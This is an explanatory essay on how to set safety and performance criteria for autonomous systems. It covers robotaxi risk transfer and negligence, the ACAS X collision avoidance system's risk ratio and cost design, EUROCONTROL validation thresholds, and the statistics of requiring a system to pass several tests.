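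One of Koopman's concerns is who bears the risk. Suppose human drivers cause the deaths of 80 vehicle occupants and 20 pedestrians. If driverless cars cut the first number to 56 and raise the second to 24, total deaths fall by 20% while pedestrian deaths rise by 20%. He wants developers to avoid increasing any group's risk. Koopman (2024) notes that the San Francisco Fire Department recorded 74 robotaxi incidents, 11 of them in the Tenderloin, a poor district. That count alone doesn't show that residents face a higher risk, because it doesn't account for how much the cars drive there or how often fire engines are called out.

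In another set of slides, Koopman (2024) argues that a good average doesn't excuse negligence, noting that safe drivers "don't get free passes to run red lights". His example is a crash in October 2023, in which another car struck a pedestrian and a Cruise robotaxi then ran over her and moved with her underneath. He says that the robotaxi should have been more cautious before the crash and should not have moved afterwards, and that statistics about other trips are irrelevant to whether it drove negligently.

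He told Autonomous Vehicle International that developers should reach an acceptable level on total harm, transferred risk, negligence, specific dangerous behaviours, ethics and equity before they optimize anything else.

Supporters of a single measure can reply that a strict ban on raising any group's risk would reject the car in the pedestrian example, even though the car prevents 20 deaths in every 100. Testing each group separately also takes much more data. If a group accounts for 2% of deaths, a zero-failure test of its fatality rate takes 50 times as many miles as the test for all deaths, or nearly 14 billion. Regulators could measure injuries instead of deaths, or accept a small increase in one group's risk in return for a large reduction elsewhere, but they would have to decide how large an increase to accept.

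Limits on specific behaviours are easier to check. A regulator doesn't have to wait for anyone to be hurt before counting how often cars run red lights or enter closed work zones. California excluded Waymo's cars from freeways for entering closed work zones, despite their good crash record on ordinary streets.

Whichever side is right about harm, total harm doesn't measure performance. A taxi that often stops and strands its passengers may hurt nobody, but it performs badly. The company needs a separate criterion for how many trips its cars complete.

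### A system whose job is safety

An aircraft collision avoidance system might seem to need only one criterion, because its intended function is safety. Airliners carry a system called TCAS that tells pilots to climb, descend or level off when another aircraft comes too close. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers developed and tested TCAS's successor, ACAS X.

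Actual collisions are too rare to count, so researchers count near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally of each other. Fewer than one in ten of these would be an actual collision. The standard measure of safety is the risk ratio:

risk ratio = P(near mid-air collision with the system) / P(near mid-air collision without it)

A ratio of 4% means that 1,000 near collisions without the system become 40 with it. Some of the 40 are unresolved, meaning that they would have happened without the system too. The others are induced, meaning that the system's advice caused a near collision between aircraft that would otherwise have passed safely. *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System for Safe, Suitable, and Acceptable Operational Performance* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) reports both kinds for simulated American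 encounters.

| Part of the risk ratio | TCAS | ACAS X |
|---|---|---|
| Unresolved | 1.90% | 0.67% |
| Induced | 1.62% | 0.81% |
| Published total | 3.60% | 1.48% |

ACAS X itself causes more than half of the near collisions that remain when it is used. A limit on the total alone could allow many more near collisions caused by the system. For example, a system with no unresolved near collisions and an induced risk of 3% would have a lower total than TCAS but would itself cause nearly twice as many near collisions.

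The risk ratio also doesn't count needless alerts. More than 80% of TCAS alerts occur during normal operations, and pilots who get too many may stop trusting them, which would also reduce safety. In simulations that MIT Lincoln Laboratory reported in 2009, the risk ratio for TCAS was 1.59% when both pilots followed its advice and 9.61% when one did not. But standard simulations use a fixed model of how pilots respond, however many false alarms they have had. The risk ratio therefore leaves out this effect, so alerts need a separate limit.

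### What the designers optimized

MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2010) proposed choosing the advice by minimizing a single cost that balances alerts against collisions. ACAS X works this way. It assigns a large cost to a near collision and smaller costs to issuing an alert, strengthening it or reversing its direction. For each situation *s* and possible advice *a*, a computer calculates

*Q*(*s*, *a*) = immediate cost + Σ P(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) × min *Q*(*s*′, *a*′)

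The sum covers every next situation *s*′, and the minimum covers the advice *a*′ available there. The program uses dynamic programming: it starts at the moment when the aircraft would meet, works backwards, and stores the resulting costs in a large table. In flight, the software averages these costs over the positions and speeds the aircraft might have, given the sensor data, and chooses the advice with the lowest average.

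The table is therefore optimized from an assumed model of how aircraft and pilots behave, so ACAS X differs from a controller trained on data. The main learned part is in the tests, where researchers simulate encounters using probabilities learned from nine months of American radar data. Others have compressed the table into a neural network, but Katz and colleagues describe that work as research.

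The designers used one combined cost to produce the advice but checked the results on many separate measures. In principle, ACAS X had to match or beat TCAS on every one. All nine versions that Holland and colleagues tested had a much lower risk ratio than TCAS, but the first reversed its advice nearly five times as often. In one simulated encounter it issued ten reversals in 21 seconds and still failed to keep the aircraft apart. The designers raised the cost of a first reversal and prohibited any further reversal by making its cost infinite.

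After 15 months of adjustments, ACAS X issued at least 50% fewer alerts than TCAS and 65% fewer reversals. It strengthened its advice 6% more often because it starts with gentler advice, and the designers accepted this exception to their rule.

### Separate passes in Europe

European authorities also set separate thresholds. EUROCONTROL's *European Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xa Change Proposal (CP)1 validation report* (2022) compares the airliner version, ACAS Xa, with TCAS. Its top-priority criteria include the following:

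| Measure | Threshold, compared with TCAS | Result for ACAS Xa |
|---|---|---|
| Risk ratio | At least 5% lower | 3.7–4.2%, against about 4.9% for TCAS |
| Unresolved and induced risk | No increase in either | Assessed separately |
| Aircraft or encounters with an alert | At least 5% fewer | About 60% fewer |
| Very close encounters with corrective advice | At least 95%, similar to TCAS | 85% with any advice, against 97% for TCAS |

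EUROCONTROL could not have measured both collisions and alerts efficiently with a single set of encounters. Near collisions are too rare in recorded traffic, so it generated 9 million encounters in which the aircraft passed within 500 feet horizontally. To count alerts in normal traffic, it used recorded encounters and added simulated ones where it needed more data. EUROCONTROL's risk ratio for TCAS is higher than the American one, which shows that a limit on the ratio means little unless it applies to a specified set of encounters.

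ACAS Xa missed the guideline for very close encounters. EUROCONTROL still recommended it, because the cases in which it gave no advice involved aircraft converging very slowly, and the simulations showed no resulting loss of safety. EUROCONTROL treated the thresholds, which date from an earlier stage of development, as only a guide. Three months before EUROCONTROL's report came out, ICAO adopted *Amendment 91 to Annex 10 Volume IV* (2022), which accepted ACAS Xa as an alternative to TCAS worldwide. ICAO cited about 20% fewer near collisions, fewer unnecessary alerts and fewer reversals.

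### Why two tests need no correction

Suppose a regulator approves a controller only if it passes both a performance test and a safety test. Each test has at most a 5% chance of passing a controller that misses its threshold. An unsafe controller must pass the safety test to be approved, so its chance of approval is at most 5%, however well it performs. A safe controller that doesn't do its job has at most a 5% chance too, because it must pass the performance test. In general,

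P(passes both) ≤ the smaller of P(passes performance) and P(passes safety)

This holds even if both tests use the same trials, since the formula doesn't assume the tests are independent. The Šidák correction is for a developer who tests several candidates and keeps any that passes, whereas requiring one controller to pass both tests gives it an extra chance to fail.

The chances of error add up only if a tester calculates two bounds from the results and claims both, whatever their values. If the tester instead fixes the thresholds in advance, the chance of wrong approval stays at 5%. If a learned controller and its runtime monitor then each passed a separate test, the results would support their combined limit with 95% confidence, and the tests could be shorter than those needed for two 97.5% bounds.

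Separate tests can also use different evidence and confidence levels. A regulator might accept 200 real landings as evidence of performance at 95% confidence, but require 99% confidence that the controller meets the safety limit and allow simulations as part of the evidence.

The extra burden falls on developers of good controllers. If a good controller has an 80% chance of passing each test, its chance of passing both is 64% if the results are independent, and could be as low as 60% if they are not. Raising each chance to 90%, which usually takes longer tests, guarantees at least an 80% chance of passing both. EUROCONTROL's scheme has ten top-priority measures. A system with an independent 95% chance of meeting each one would have a 60% chance of meeting all ten.

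With so many measures, assessors will often want to excuse a failure by a system that is good overall. This may be sensible, but the 5% limit on wrong approvals no longer applies if assessors decide which failures to excuse after seeing the results. They can keep the limit by deciding before the test which measures are mandatory and which they will weigh against each other.
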